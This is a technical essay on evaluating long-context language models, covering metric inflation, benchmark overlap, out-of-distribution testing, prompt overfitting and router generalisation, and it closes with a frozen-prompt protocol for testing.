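Token F1 can give too much credit to a wrong answer as well as too little to a right one. For LV-Eval, Yuan and colleagues measured this inflation by comparing a model's score with the highest score it should be able to get. ChatGLM3-6B-32k has a window about an eighth as long as LV-Eval's longest texts, so it should score at most about 12.5 if the answers are spread evenly through the text and the model can't guess them. On one Chinese dataset its plain F1 was 26.43, more than twice that maximum.

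The replacement metric has two stages. Annotators mark the keywords in each reference answer, and a reply that contains too few of them (under 40 per cent for English) gets 0. Other replies get an F1 score that ignores common words such as "of". The keyword stage alone brought ChatGLM3's score down to 15.45, and ignoring common words as well brought it to 8.38, below the ceiling. The method avoids the cost of an LLM judge, but people have to mark the keywords, and a correct answer that uses other words can still get 0.

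LV-Eval also makes its texts harder by inserting facts that resemble the right one. GPT-4 drafted these facts, and annotators revised any that contradicted the original text. For a question about Albert Einstein, the text may also mention an Italian astronomer called Albert Beverley. On one English dataset at 16,000 words, the additions lowered ChatGLM3's score from 41.46 to 31.97, and five other models lost 0.5 to 4.9 points. A high score on text without such distractions may therefore only show that the relevant passage was easy to recognise.

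### How well one task predicts another

For HELMET, Yen and colleagues measured how closely synthetic tests predict performance on more practical tasks. They ranked 35 chat models on each task at 128,000 tokens and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the practical ones, and the correlation between RULER's overall score and every category was below 0.85. As with MiniLongBench, the wide range of models inflates these correlations, and a synthetic score is a much poorer guide when comparing two good models.

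The plain needle test was a poor predictor partly because most models got either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, which made them hard to rank. Tests with several similar needles produced a wider spread of scores. The best predictors were questions such as HotpotQA's, where the surrounding passages came from a search for the same question but didn't contain the answer. LOFT fills its texts with randomly chosen passages, which are easier to ignore.

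The practical tasks don't agree closely with each other either. The table shows three models' scores at 128,000 tokens.

| HELMET category | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 99.9 | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 70.2 | 71.1 | 59.5 |
| Answers with citations | 44.3 | 43.6 | 2.9 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 50.0 | 59.7 | 14.0 |
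| Questions on long documents | 59.3 | 59.6 | 43.2 |
| Summaries | 43.2 | 46.4 | 27.0 |
| Learning from many examples | 86.3 | 79.4 | 83.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B beats Gemini at synthetic recall and at learning from many examples, but it can hardly write an answer with correct citations. It would rank ahead of Gemini on a benchmark using only the first and last rows, and far behind on one using the other five. GPT-4o and Gemini have almost the same overall average, 64.8 and 64.4, but differ by nearly 10 points on ranking passages. Yen and colleagues recommend the questions on retrieved passages for quick checks during development, and the full range of categories for a final evaluation.

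## What counts as out-of-distribution for a long-context test?

High scores can also come from tuning a prompt, a threshold or model weights on questions from one benchmark, and those choices may work only on that benchmark. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks for this by using a different kind of data. Researchers use the term for anything from unfamiliar documents to a benchmark with another question format, so readers need to know what changed to interpret a claim of good OOD performance.

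### The definition

Let *x* be an input (the document, the question and the instructions) and *y* the correct output. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each pair. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, defines a shift as a difference between two such distributions:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{dev}}(x, y), \qquad \text{where } p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

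Two random samples from one pool always differ a little, but they have the same distribution because the same process produced them.

Either factor on the right can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs *p*(*x*) change, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same, but the correct outputs *p*(*y* | *x*) change. The review's example is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If both factors change, it is a full shift.

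Many other authors call a label shift a "concept shift". *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) does so too, but notes that some use the term for any change of distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes at test time.

For a router, *x* is the input it receives before choosing, and *y* is the ideal label, which depends partly on the model that writes the answer. In Chen and colleagues' LaRA tests, full reading was strictly better on 18 per cent of questions when Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and on 40 per cent when the larger Qwen3-30B did. A rule fitted to the smaller model would therefore make many mistakes with the larger one.

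One remedy in the 2022 review is to add the missing information to the input, which turns a label shift into a covariate shift. Chen and colleagues do this by including the answer model's name and the retrieval settings in the router prompt. The router still has to predict what difference a stronger model makes.

### What can change in a long-context test

| What changes | Example | Main effect |
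|---|---|---|
| Documents | Develop on financial reports, test on novels | Inputs |
| Task | Develop on questions about single facts, test on comparisons | Inputs |
| Length | Train on 16,000 tokens, test on 128,000 | Inputs |
| Language | Develop on English texts, test on Arabic ones | Inputs |
| Answer format | Develop on open questions, test on four-option ones | Inputs and correct outputs |
| Scoring rule | Replace true-or-false marks with a scale from 1 to 4 | What counts as correct, and so the ideal labels |
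| Retriever settings | Give the answer model 50 passages instead of 5 | A router's ideal labels |
| Answer model | Replace a small model with a large one | A router's ideal labels |

The last column depends on the router's inputs. For example, if they don't include the document's length, they can look much the same when documents get longer, while the ideal labels change.

Several of these changes often occur together. *LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) has 7,903 items in Arabic and English, some of which ask a question in one language about a document in the other. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs about 2.0 tokens for an Arabic word and 1.26 for an English one, so a 128,000-token window holds roughly 64,000 words of Arabic or 101,000 of English. Switching from English to Arabic at the same word count therefore also makes the input nearly 60 per cent longer in tokens. The Arabic and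 English documents in LC-Eval also aren't translations of each other, so a difference in scores could come from the texts as well as the language.

### Four ways to separate development and test data

The mildest design is a random split by question, which produces an in-domain test. Suppose a team has 20 annual reports with 10 questions about each. It shuffles the 200 questions and puts 140 in the development set and 60 in the test set. The chance that a given report has no question in the test set is

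$$\prod_{i=0}^{9} \frac{140 - i}{200 - i} \approx 0.026$$

The chance that a report has no questions in the development set is negligible, so on average 19.5 of the 20 reports have questions in both the development and test sets. Nearly every test question is therefore about a report the team has already worked with. Suppose retrieval fails on one report because its tables converted badly to text. A router that is given titles could learn to choose full reading for that title, which would raise its test score but wouldn't help with any other report.

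A stricter design keeps all the questions about a document on the same side of the split, here with 14 reports for development and 6 for testing. Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD by article. Chen and colleagues stratified their LaRA split by document type, task and length, which gives both sides a similar mix but doesn't guarantee that a document's questions stay together.

Splitting by document makes the result less precise than the number of questions suggests, because questions about one report tend to succeed or fail together. If results on two questions about the same report have correlation *ρ*, and each report has *m* questions, then *n* questions carry about as much information as

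$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 test questions are equivalent to about 21. More documents would help more than more questions about the same six.

The next step is to hold out a whole dataset from a suite. *Beyond Static RAG* (Vabbilisetty, Boddepalli and colleagues, 2026) did this by setting a router's thresholds on LongBench's Qasper and testing it on MultiFieldQA. The documents and questions are new, but both datasets contain English texts that average about 4,000 words, and LongBench scores both by token F1.

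Moving to a different benchmark, such as from LaRA to LongBench v2, can change many things at once. This is closer to how people use a method in practice, but it makes it hard to tell which change caused a drop in performance. Splitting one dataset by length lets a researcher control what differs between the two parts, but makes the test less realistic.

### How much L-Eval and LongBench overlap

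A different benchmark is not always a large shift, because benchmarks often reuse the same sources. L-Eval and LongBench share five datasets:

| Dataset | Questions in L-Eval | Average length in L-Eval (tokens) | Items in LongBench | Average length in LongBench (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 182 | 62,335 | 200 | 18,409 |
| Qasper | 160 | 5,019 | 200 | 3,619 |
| QMSum | 156 | 16,692 | 200 | 10,614 |
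| GovReport | 13 | 7,495 | 200 | 8,734 |
| MultiNews | 11 | 7,320 | 200 | 2,113 |

These datasets supply 522 of L-Eval's 2,197 questions (24 per cent), including 45 per cent of the open-ended ones. They also supply 1,000 of LongBench's 4,750 items. If a team developed a prompt on LongBench and tested it on all of L-Eval, about a quarter of the test questions would come from datasets the team had already used. Removing those datasets would leave L-Eval with 15 tasks and 1,675 questions.

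Even those 15 tasks aren't wholly separate, since L-Eval's Natural Questions task uses Wikipedia pages, as do several LongBench datasets. Datasets with the same name can also differ. NarrativeQA texts are more than twice as long in L-Eval as in LongBench, and An and colleagues list Project Gutenberg as the source for L-Eval, while Bai and colleagues list literature and film for LongBench. A tester has to compare the documents and questions themselves to find out whether two benchmarks overlap.

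Training data can overlap with a test in the same way. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models to reason over long texts, using questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. They then tested the models on five LongBench datasets, three of which come from those same sources. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 23.5 points on average, with gains of 28.6 on the three familiar datasets and 15.8 on the other two, NarrativeQA and Qasper. Some of that difference may arise because the datasets leave different amounts of room for improvement, but 15.8 is still the better estimate of the gain on unfamiliar questions.

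### Why the term fits a router better than an answer model

A test is out-of-distribution if its data differ from the development data, so classifying it requires knowing what the development data were. This is feasible for a small router if its only adjustable parts are a few thresholds that its developers set on a known list of documents. Anyone can then check whether the test documents differ from those on the list.

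This is rarely feasible for an answer model. Most developers don't publish their training data, and a large web collection may contain the test documents, discussions of them or the benchmark itself. The 2022 review uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking for one. One of its examples is BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for language models. Some of the tasks are meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models tested on them weren't public.

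Many routers are language models, so a router's prompt may have been written without using LongBench v2 even though the model that reads it was trained on the benchmark. An accurate claim therefore names the part that someone developed and the data they used, for example "this prompt is out-of-distribution relative to LaRA". Running the same model with and without the prompt also helps, because the model's training is the same in both runs.

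### Training on short texts and testing on long ones

Length is the easiest property to change on its own. Training on very long texts is expensive, so researchers often want to know whether training on shorter ones is enough. Wang and colleagues trained their models on texts of about 16,000 tokens. To make the task harder, they hid many of the questions in the text, each at the end of a chain of random codes in which one code pointed to the next. The model had to follow the chain to find the question, then answer it. The table shows the model's scores on the synthetic benchmark RULER.

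| Length | Qwen2.5-7B before training | After LoongRL training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 1.1 |
| 32,000 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 1.9 |
| 64,000 | 81.8 | 86.2 | 4.4 |
| 128,000 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 7.4 |

The benefit of training grew on texts eight times as long. The trained model's score still fell by nearly 17 points, so Wang and colleagues' phrase "consistently strong performance" is too generous. The experiment shows that an improvement learned on short texts can help on long ones, but not that a model can learn to read long texts from short examples alone, because the original Qwen model already had a 128,000-token window. The task was also partly familiar, since the training data included 1,024 retrieval items in RULER's style.

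*MemAgent* (2025) describes a model that reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens, rewrites a memory of about 1,000 tokens after each chunk, and then answers from the memory alone. The team trained it on texts of 60,000 tokens and tested it on up to 3.5 million. They built the test in the same way as the first stage of the training data so that little but length changed. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.3 at 7,000 tokens and 71.9 at 3.5 million. However, the model never processes more than about 8,000 tokens at once, so a longer document only adds more steps of the same length, about 700 instead of the 12 in training.

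In *MemTrain*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) added an earlier training stage in which the model reads Wikipedia passages with a name or number masked out and has to restore it from memory. These training texts were 24,000 to 40,000 tokens long. For comparison, the team also retrained MemAgent without this stage. All the models in the table below started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both teams used the same long version of HotpotQA.

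| Length | Original model, whole document | MemAgent, retrained | MemTrain, then MemAgent | MemAgent, first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| 28,000 | 35.2 | 62.5 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| 112,000 | 10.2 | 55.5 | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| 448,000 | 1.6 | 46.9 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| 896,000 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 68.8 | 74.2 |

With the extra stage, the score fell by 8.6 points between 28,000 and 896,000 tokens, compared with 21.1 without it. But the retrained MemAgent scored far lower than the published one, by 33 points at the longest length, even though Li, Xing and colleagues say they followed the published settings. All the scores are close to multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions at each length and a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 33-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The original training had a second stage with more varied texts, which may partly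 explain the gap. Generalisation to long texts can evidently depend on training details that are easy to miss.

The original Qwen model is also a poor control in this comparison because it received the whole document at once, which far exceeded its window at the longest lengths, while the others read in chunks. A fairer control is the untrained model with the same chunked reading. *MemAgent* includes this control, which did better than whole-document reading, but its performance still declined substantially as the texts grew, so the training itself made a difference.

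Success with longer texts doesn't guarantee success with other tasks. MemAgent training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on LongBench's question-answering datasets from 34.7 to 48.2. The model's average ROUGE recall barely changed on summaries of government reports, from 19.26 to 19.34, and rose from 28.99 to 31.27 on meeting summaries. ROUGE may understate the improvement in the summaries.

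### Harder questions or poor generalisation?

A lower score on a new benchmark is easy to misread. Suppose a router matches the ideal label on 75 per cent of the questions in the benchmark used to develop it, but only 60 per cent in a new one. Its rules may have been too specific to the first benchmark, or the new questions may be harder for any method to route.

The simplest control is to run a method that nobody tuned on either benchmark. Let *A* be the score of the tuned method and *B* that of the untuned one. The advantage lost in the move is

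$$(A_{\text{dev}} - B_{\text{dev}}) - (A_{\text{test}} - B_{\text{test}})$$

LoongRL training raised the RULER score by 1.1 points at the development length of 16,000 tokens and by 7.4 points at the test length of 128,000, so the difference is 1.1 − 7.4 = −6.3. The trained model's score fell at the longer length, but the original model's fell further, so the decline came from the difficulty of longer texts. The original model had little room to improve at 16,000 tokens, where it already scored 92.3, but training also removed a larger share of the errors at 128,000 tokens (24 per cent) than at 16,000 (14 per cent).

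The natural untuned baselines for a router are always picking RAG and always picking full reading, and Chen and colleagues report both on each of their benchmarks. These baselines also help when benchmarks are scored differently, since an average of 3.4 out of 4 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 50 per cent. They show how much there is to gain from routing, but not how well a router could do on the new questions.

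That requires a second router, developed in the same way on part of the new benchmark. If the second router gets 62 per cent of the remaining questions right and the transferred router gets 60 per cent, the new benchmark is hard and little was lost in the transfer. If the second router gets 80 per cent, the transferred one generalised poorly. This control leaves fewer questions for testing, which is a problem on a small benchmark. Setting aside half of LongBench v2's 503 questions would raise the margin of error on a score of 60 per cent from about 4 points to about 6.

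## How do prompts and routing rules become fitted to the development data?

A developer who tries several prompts on the same questions and keeps the highest-scoring one has trained a system on those questions, even though no model weights have changed. Because the prompt was chosen for its score on those questions, it will usually score higher on them than on new ones, partly through luck and partly because some of its rules suit only that dataset. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats prompt-writing as a standard machine-learning problem, in which the search finds a prompt with low error on a finite sample but the goal is low error on other data.

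In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers who claimed models could learn a task from a handful of examples had often used many more to choose the prompt. They tested how well nine models recalled facts such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind of fact. When they chose a prompt using only five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the prompt that did best on held-out data. Part of that gap may be luck, if the same examples were used both to choose the best prompt and to measure its accuracy.

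### The choices open to a developer

Wording is only one of the things a developer can adjust while watching the scores. The examples below are invented.

| Choice | How it can become fitted |
|---|---|
| Wording | Keep a phrase because it gets two more questions right |
| Decision rules | Add "use full reading for comparisons" after looking at the errors |
| Tie-breaking | Send doubtful cases to RAG because most development questions favour it |
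| Thresholds | Raise a length limit from 4,000 to 4,300 words to capture one document |
| Chunk size | Choose 600 tokens because 300 splits a few important tables |
| Number of passages | Choose five because most development answers are in one place |
| Judge prompt | Revise the marking instructions until the method does well |
| Metric | Report token F1 because it favours the method more than exact match does |

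Three options for each of these eight choices make 6,561 possible systems. A developer will try only a few, but readers need to know roughly how many were tried to judge the final score. The judge prompt and the metric need particular care, because changing them can raise the score without changing any answers.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and tests them on 478 questions, about a fifth of LaRA. Each score will differ from 70 by chance, with a standard error of 2.1 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

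$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{478}} \approx 0.021, \qquad 1.87 \times 0.021 \approx 0.039$$

The winning prompt therefore appears to be about 74 per cent accurate, which is 3.9 points too high. Its expected score on new questions is still 70 per cent. With only 48 development questions, the standard error is 6.6 points and the winner's score is about 12 points too high.

| Equally good prompts tried | Average excess on 478 questions | Average excess on 48 questions |
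|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 3.9 points | 12 points |

A small development set inflates the best prompt's score more than a long list of prompts does. Choosing the better of two prompts on 48 questions inflates its score about as much as choosing the best of 20 on 478.

Small development sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether claims were supported by evidence each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, their scores differed by more than 8 points.

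The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the prompts are equally good. If one prompt is really 10 points better than the rest, it will nearly always score highest on the 478 questions, and selecting it will inflate its score very little.

### Why correlated errors shrink the effect

The prompts' errors are rarely independent, because the same model answers the same questions each time. Some questions are too hard under any prompt, and others are easy under all of them. An unusually easy set of questions therefore raises all the scores together and gives no prompt an advantage. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, the average excess for 20 prompts is about

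$$1.87 \times \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

A correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess on 478 questions, from 3.9 points to about 2.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, one classifier was right and the other wrong on 15 per cent of the images, compared with 38 per cent if their errors had been independent. For systems of equal accuracy, 1 − *ρ* is the first figure divided by the second, about 0.39. Prompts as similar as these classifiers would have an average excess of about 2.5 points instead of 3.9.

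Prompts can be less alike than that. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared the same model's answers before and after an automatic rewrite of its prompt. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 14 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers switched between right and wrong, compared with about 36 per cent if the errors had been independent. On legal questions about hearsay, 35 per cent switched, close to the 42 per cent expected for independent errors. Similarity would reduce the excess to about 2.4 points on MMLU, but only to 3.6 on the hearsay questions.

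The calculation also assumes that the developer wrote all 20 prompts before seeing any scores. In practice, people read the errors and revise. According to Mania and colleagues, if *k* systems are fixed in advance and tested on *n* questions, the possible error grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*), but with repeated revision it can grow as √(*k*/*n*). For 20 systems, the second expression is about 2.6 times the first.

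Researchers seldom see overfitting this severe. Those who collected new ImageNet images after years of reuse of the old ones found little or no overfitting from that reuse, and Mania and colleagues argue that the similarity between classifiers helps explain why. But the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, about 100 times the number of questions in LongBench v2, so the result is only weak evidence that reuse is harmless for long-context benchmarks.

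### Easy questions and benchmark labels

A rule can also fit the development data in ways that don't depend on luck, for example by reflecting its share of easy questions. These tend to produce ties, which count in RAG's favour, so a router that chooses RAG more often scores better on a benchmark with many easy questions.

For example, suppose a router relies only on whether a question asks for a comparison. In each of two benchmarks, comparisons make up 60 per cent of the questions that need full reading and 20 per cent of those that don't. The benchmarks differ only in the share of questions that need full reading.

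| Rule | Route accuracy when 20% need full reading | Route accuracy when 50% need full reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always RAG | 80% | 50% |
| Full reading for comparisons, otherwise RAG | 76% | 70% |

A developer working on the first benchmark would reasonably choose "always RAG", but on the second benchmark that rule would do 20 points worse than the other one. Collecting more development questions from the first benchmark wouldn't help, because the clue is equally informative on both. A phrase such as "if in doubt, choose RAG" can fit a prompt to the development data in the same way.

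Prompts and routing rules can also become fitted to the development data by relying on labels that exist in only one benchmark. A rule that uses RAG for hallucination questions and full reading for comparison questions should do well on LaRA, but users' questions come without labels, and LongBench v2 has different categories.

A router can become fitted to the development data even if it is not given the labels. A developer who knows that LaRA has many unanswerable questions might tell the router to look for them and choose RAG. Every LongBench v2 question has a correct option, so on that benchmark the instruction can only waste effort or cause mistakes. The word "why" in LaRA's reasoning questions could also act as a hidden label. Removing the labels and rewording the questions would show how much a router depends on such cues.

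### The Tri-Metric Router

The router that Vabbilisetty and colleagues moved from Qasper to MultiFieldQA, called the Tri-Metric Router, decides how to give a document to a small language model on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, where long inputs can crash the system. It follows three rules:

1. If the document has fewer than 1,500 words, use the full text.
2. If it has more than 4,332 words, use BM25 to extract the most relevant sentences, up to 4,096 tokens.
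3. If its length is in between, use a second model to cut the text by half. Keep the full text, however, if the document has many technical keywords or an unusually varied vocabulary.

The thresholds came from 100 Qasper documents. The 4,332-word figure depends on timings from only 21 of them, and Vabbilisetty and colleagues acknowledge it could be off by 500 to 1,000 words.

The best choice for a document is defined here as the fastest option that doesn't crash, even if it leads to a wrong answer. The router made that choice for 99 per cent of the Qasper documents, which include those used to set its thresholds. With the thresholds unchanged, it did so for 88.5 per cent of 50 documents from MultiFieldQA. Always using BM25, which involves none of these thresholds, matched the best choice for 83.1 per cent of documents on Qasper and 79.2 per cent on MultiFieldQA. The router's lead over BM25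 fell from 15.9 points to 9.3. Fitting could account for those 6.6 points of the router's 10.5-point drop, and the rest would come from the new documents being harder to route.

The published figures aren't reliable enough to measure the gap that precisely. With 50 documents, 88.5 per cent would be 44.25 documents, and the 19 per cent that reportedly crashed when the system always compressed the text would be 9.5, though averaging over repeated runs could produce such fractions. The two methods that often crash also have identical F1 scores on both datasets, 15.1 and 34.6, with identical margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake. The 4.4-point margin given for the 88.5 per cent is about one standard error for 50 documents, so a 95 per cent margin would be about 9 points. The study is more useful as an example of how to test fixed thresholds on new data than as a measurement of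 how much performance they lose.

### Optimised prompts on new questions

Automatic prompt optimisers make the same kinds of choices as a human developer, but faster. A language model repeatedly reads the errors and rewrites the prompt, and the optimiser keeps the version with the best validation score. Because the process is automatic, researchers can repeat it and measure how much of the improvement carries over to new questions.

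In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompts of a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one set. A reward between 0 and 1 measured whether the answer was right and the citations supported it. They ran the whole process three times.

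| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The improvement was real in every run, but in the first, the validation score overstated it by a factor of about 2.6. Lumer and colleagues reject memorisation as the explanation, even though nearly half of that run's winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, about the same as on new topics. Memorised answers could have improved the score only slightly, since the system already passed the check for correct answers 92 per cent of the time. They also couldn't have helped much on the validation tasks, which covered other topics.

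Lumer and colleagues instead blame selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, and their numbers are consistent with this. The gain on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, calculated from the published effect size. The gap of 0.123 in the first run is a little under two standard errors, which is not surprising for the best of several candidates.

Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller drop between validation and test gains. Across 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. Results varied widely. On the hearsay questions, GPT-4.1 Mini improved from 76 to 96 per cent on 25 validation questions but answered only one more of 49 test questions correctly. On a task of removing private details from requests, the same model gained 23.3 points in validation and 26.3 in the test.

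In another experiment, the optimiser was allowed to see the 64 hearsay test questions. Accuracy rose from 68.8 to 73.4 per cent when the questions were hidden, but reached 95.3 per cent when they were used as feedback, so a prompt can evidently store a lot of information about a small test.

These test sets came from the same sources as the development data, or from the same task on new topics. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, tested a larger change. They optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also tested prompts from one set of school mathematics problems on another. They argue that optimised prompts fail on new data because the prompts accumulate narrow rules. In a counting task, for example, a rule about whether tomatoes are vegetables helps only when tomatoes appear, while "list each item before counting" applies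 to any input.

With Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, prompts from the REVOLVE optimiser scored lower on all six test sets than a plain instruction to reason step by step. On seven-object logic puzzles, they scored 38.7 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for the plain instruction. But with Llama-3.1-8B, REVOLVE's prompts raised accuracy on seven-object tracking puzzles from 48.5 to 65.4 per cent. Fu and colleagues had optimised all the prompts using a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the losses may come from the change of model rather than the change of puzzles. Their own optimiser, which discourages long prompts and narrow rules, scored 55.2 per cent on the logic puzzles with Phi-3.5-Mini and 76.6 per cent on the tracking puzzles with Llama-3.1-8B.

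Losses can also be very small. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), an automatic process refined prompts for extracting information from hospital discharge notes, and the researchers measured how well the outputs of different prompts agreed. Agreement changed little between the 150 notes used for refinement and 150 others tested once at the end, and it declined slightly on samples of 1,000 and 5,000 notes. However, agreement is only weak evidence that the extracted information was correct.

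### Learned routers on new data

Most research on learned routers concerns choosing between language models, not between RAG and full reading. In both cases, the router has to predict from a question which option will do better. In *ICL-Router*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four routers to choose among eight small models. They tested the routers on new questions from the five training datasets and on five other datasets. The table shows each router's average accuracy minus that of each of two baselines.

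| Router | Lead over best single model, familiar datasets | Same, new datasets | Lead over best model for each dataset, familiar datasets | Same, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL-Router | 7.2 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| EmbedLLM | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | −2.9 |
| RouterDC | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| MODEL-SAT | 2.6 | 3.2 | −1.5 | −2.7 |

On new datasets, the routers lost little compared with using one model for everything, and two of them gained slightly. They did much worse against the best model for each dataset, but picking that model requires the test results, which nobody has in advance. The first comparison is therefore the better guide to whether a router is worth using.

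Other studies of RouterDC got different results. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), RouterDC averaged 44.6 per cent on three unseen tasks, while always using the largest model scored 64.5. A router trained only on the results of the models it had chosen, rather than on every model's results, scored 66.1. *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers questions about images, gives RouterDC a combined score for quality and cost of 73.3 on familiar datasets and 68.9 on unseen ones. A router's ability to generalise evidently depends on the models and datasets as well as the method, so a good OOD result in one study may not hold in another.

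A larger shift between training and test data can also make routing harder. *SeLMRoute* (2026) reports that accuracy fell when training left out a whole dataset, and that routing was harder still when it left out a whole subject area, such as mathematics or code.

*LLM Router* (2026) has a better control than most of these comparisons. It trained six routers on science and mathematics questions and tested them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. It then trained the same routers on a mixture of data and tested them on the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference in scores. Five of the routers scored between 0.4 and 4.1 points lower with the narrower training. GraphRouter scored 5.7 points lower, falling from first place with 91.3 per cent to fourth with 85.6. A developer who picked the router with the best in-domain score would have made a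 poor choice for new subjects.

Simple routing methods often do as well as complex ones. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods on 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally, and that several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. In the out-of-distribution tests of *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model when cost was ignored, though a router can still be worth using if it gives similar answers for less money.

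In *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval*, Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru (2026) found that a simple router matched more elaborate ones. The router looks up the 40 most similar past questions, averages each model's scores on them and picks the model with the highest average. It worked about as well with 53 past questions as with 535. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the questions to look like hurried messages from real users, the best scores of this router and two others changed by at most 2 points. However, this test changed only the wording, which is a much milder shift than moving to a new benchmark.

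## How does a frozen-prompt protocol work, and what does it fail to prevent?

Researchers usually guard against the selection effect by fixing the prompt before running the test. They also fix prompts to make models comparable, and the two practices are easy to confuse.

The designers of a benchmark fix one prompt so that every model gets the same instructions. LongBench has one template per dataset. For HELMET, Yen and colleagues also refined the worked examples in the prompts, which reduces differences in output format and lets them test base models. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LOOM-Scope*, a program that runs 22 long-context benchmarks under common settings, because results from different benchmarks contradicted each other. For example, GLM-9B slightly outscores Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench v2, but Llama clearly wins on LongReason. Common settings can only remove differences caused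 by the set-up, and the benchmarks also have different questions.

A "frozen prompt" here is one that a method's developer fixes so that the test questions can't influence it. This is separate from using the same prompt for every model. A team could tune one prompt on the test questions and then use it for every model, or it could freeze a different prompt for each model without looking at the test.

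### The procedure

The steps below combine practices from recent studies with guidance from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, an international network that develops methods for testing AI.

1. Split the development benchmark by document into training, validation and test sets, and check them for shared text.
2. Write and revise candidate prompts using the training set only.
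3. Compare the candidates on the validation set and choose one.
4. Save the prompt and every setting in a file with a date and a hash. Include the name of the OOD benchmark and the main comparison.
5. Run the in-domain test once.
6. Run the OOD test without editing the prompt.
7. Report every run, including failures and departures from the plan.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the items used for the reported result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes", and suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and keeping the rest for the final result. On LongBench v2, that split would leave only 101 to 151 test questions, with a margin of error of 8 to 10 points on a score of 60 per cent. It is better to develop the prompt on another benchmark and keep all 503 questions for the test.

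*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) checks for overlap by flagging any test item that shares a run of five moderately common words with an item used in the prompt search.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so anyone can later confirm that a published prompt matches the one its developers recorded. This doesn't stop a developer from recording ten prompts and publishing only the one that scored best, so the list of recorded plans also has to be public. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has such a list, which includes a test that found no effect and one that never ran.

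The rule about running the test once needs an exception for technical failures, and developers should also write that exception down in advance. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* allowed one change of graphics card and driver before the first call of a replication run, and any later change would have stopped the run.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, follows much of this procedure. The researchers froze every setting using development data. They then wrote down each main claim, the test result that would support it and the text they would publish if it failed. After that, they scored the test set once. Some of their limits were generous. A value that had to stay low could rise 0.10 above its development level and still count as a success.

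### What to freeze besides the wording

| Part | What to record | What a later change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version and provider of the router and the answer model | Change the answers and the ideal labels |
| Sampling | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, number of runs | Let the developer keep the luckiest run |
| Retriever | Chunk size, overlap, search models, number of passages | Make RAG stronger or weaker |
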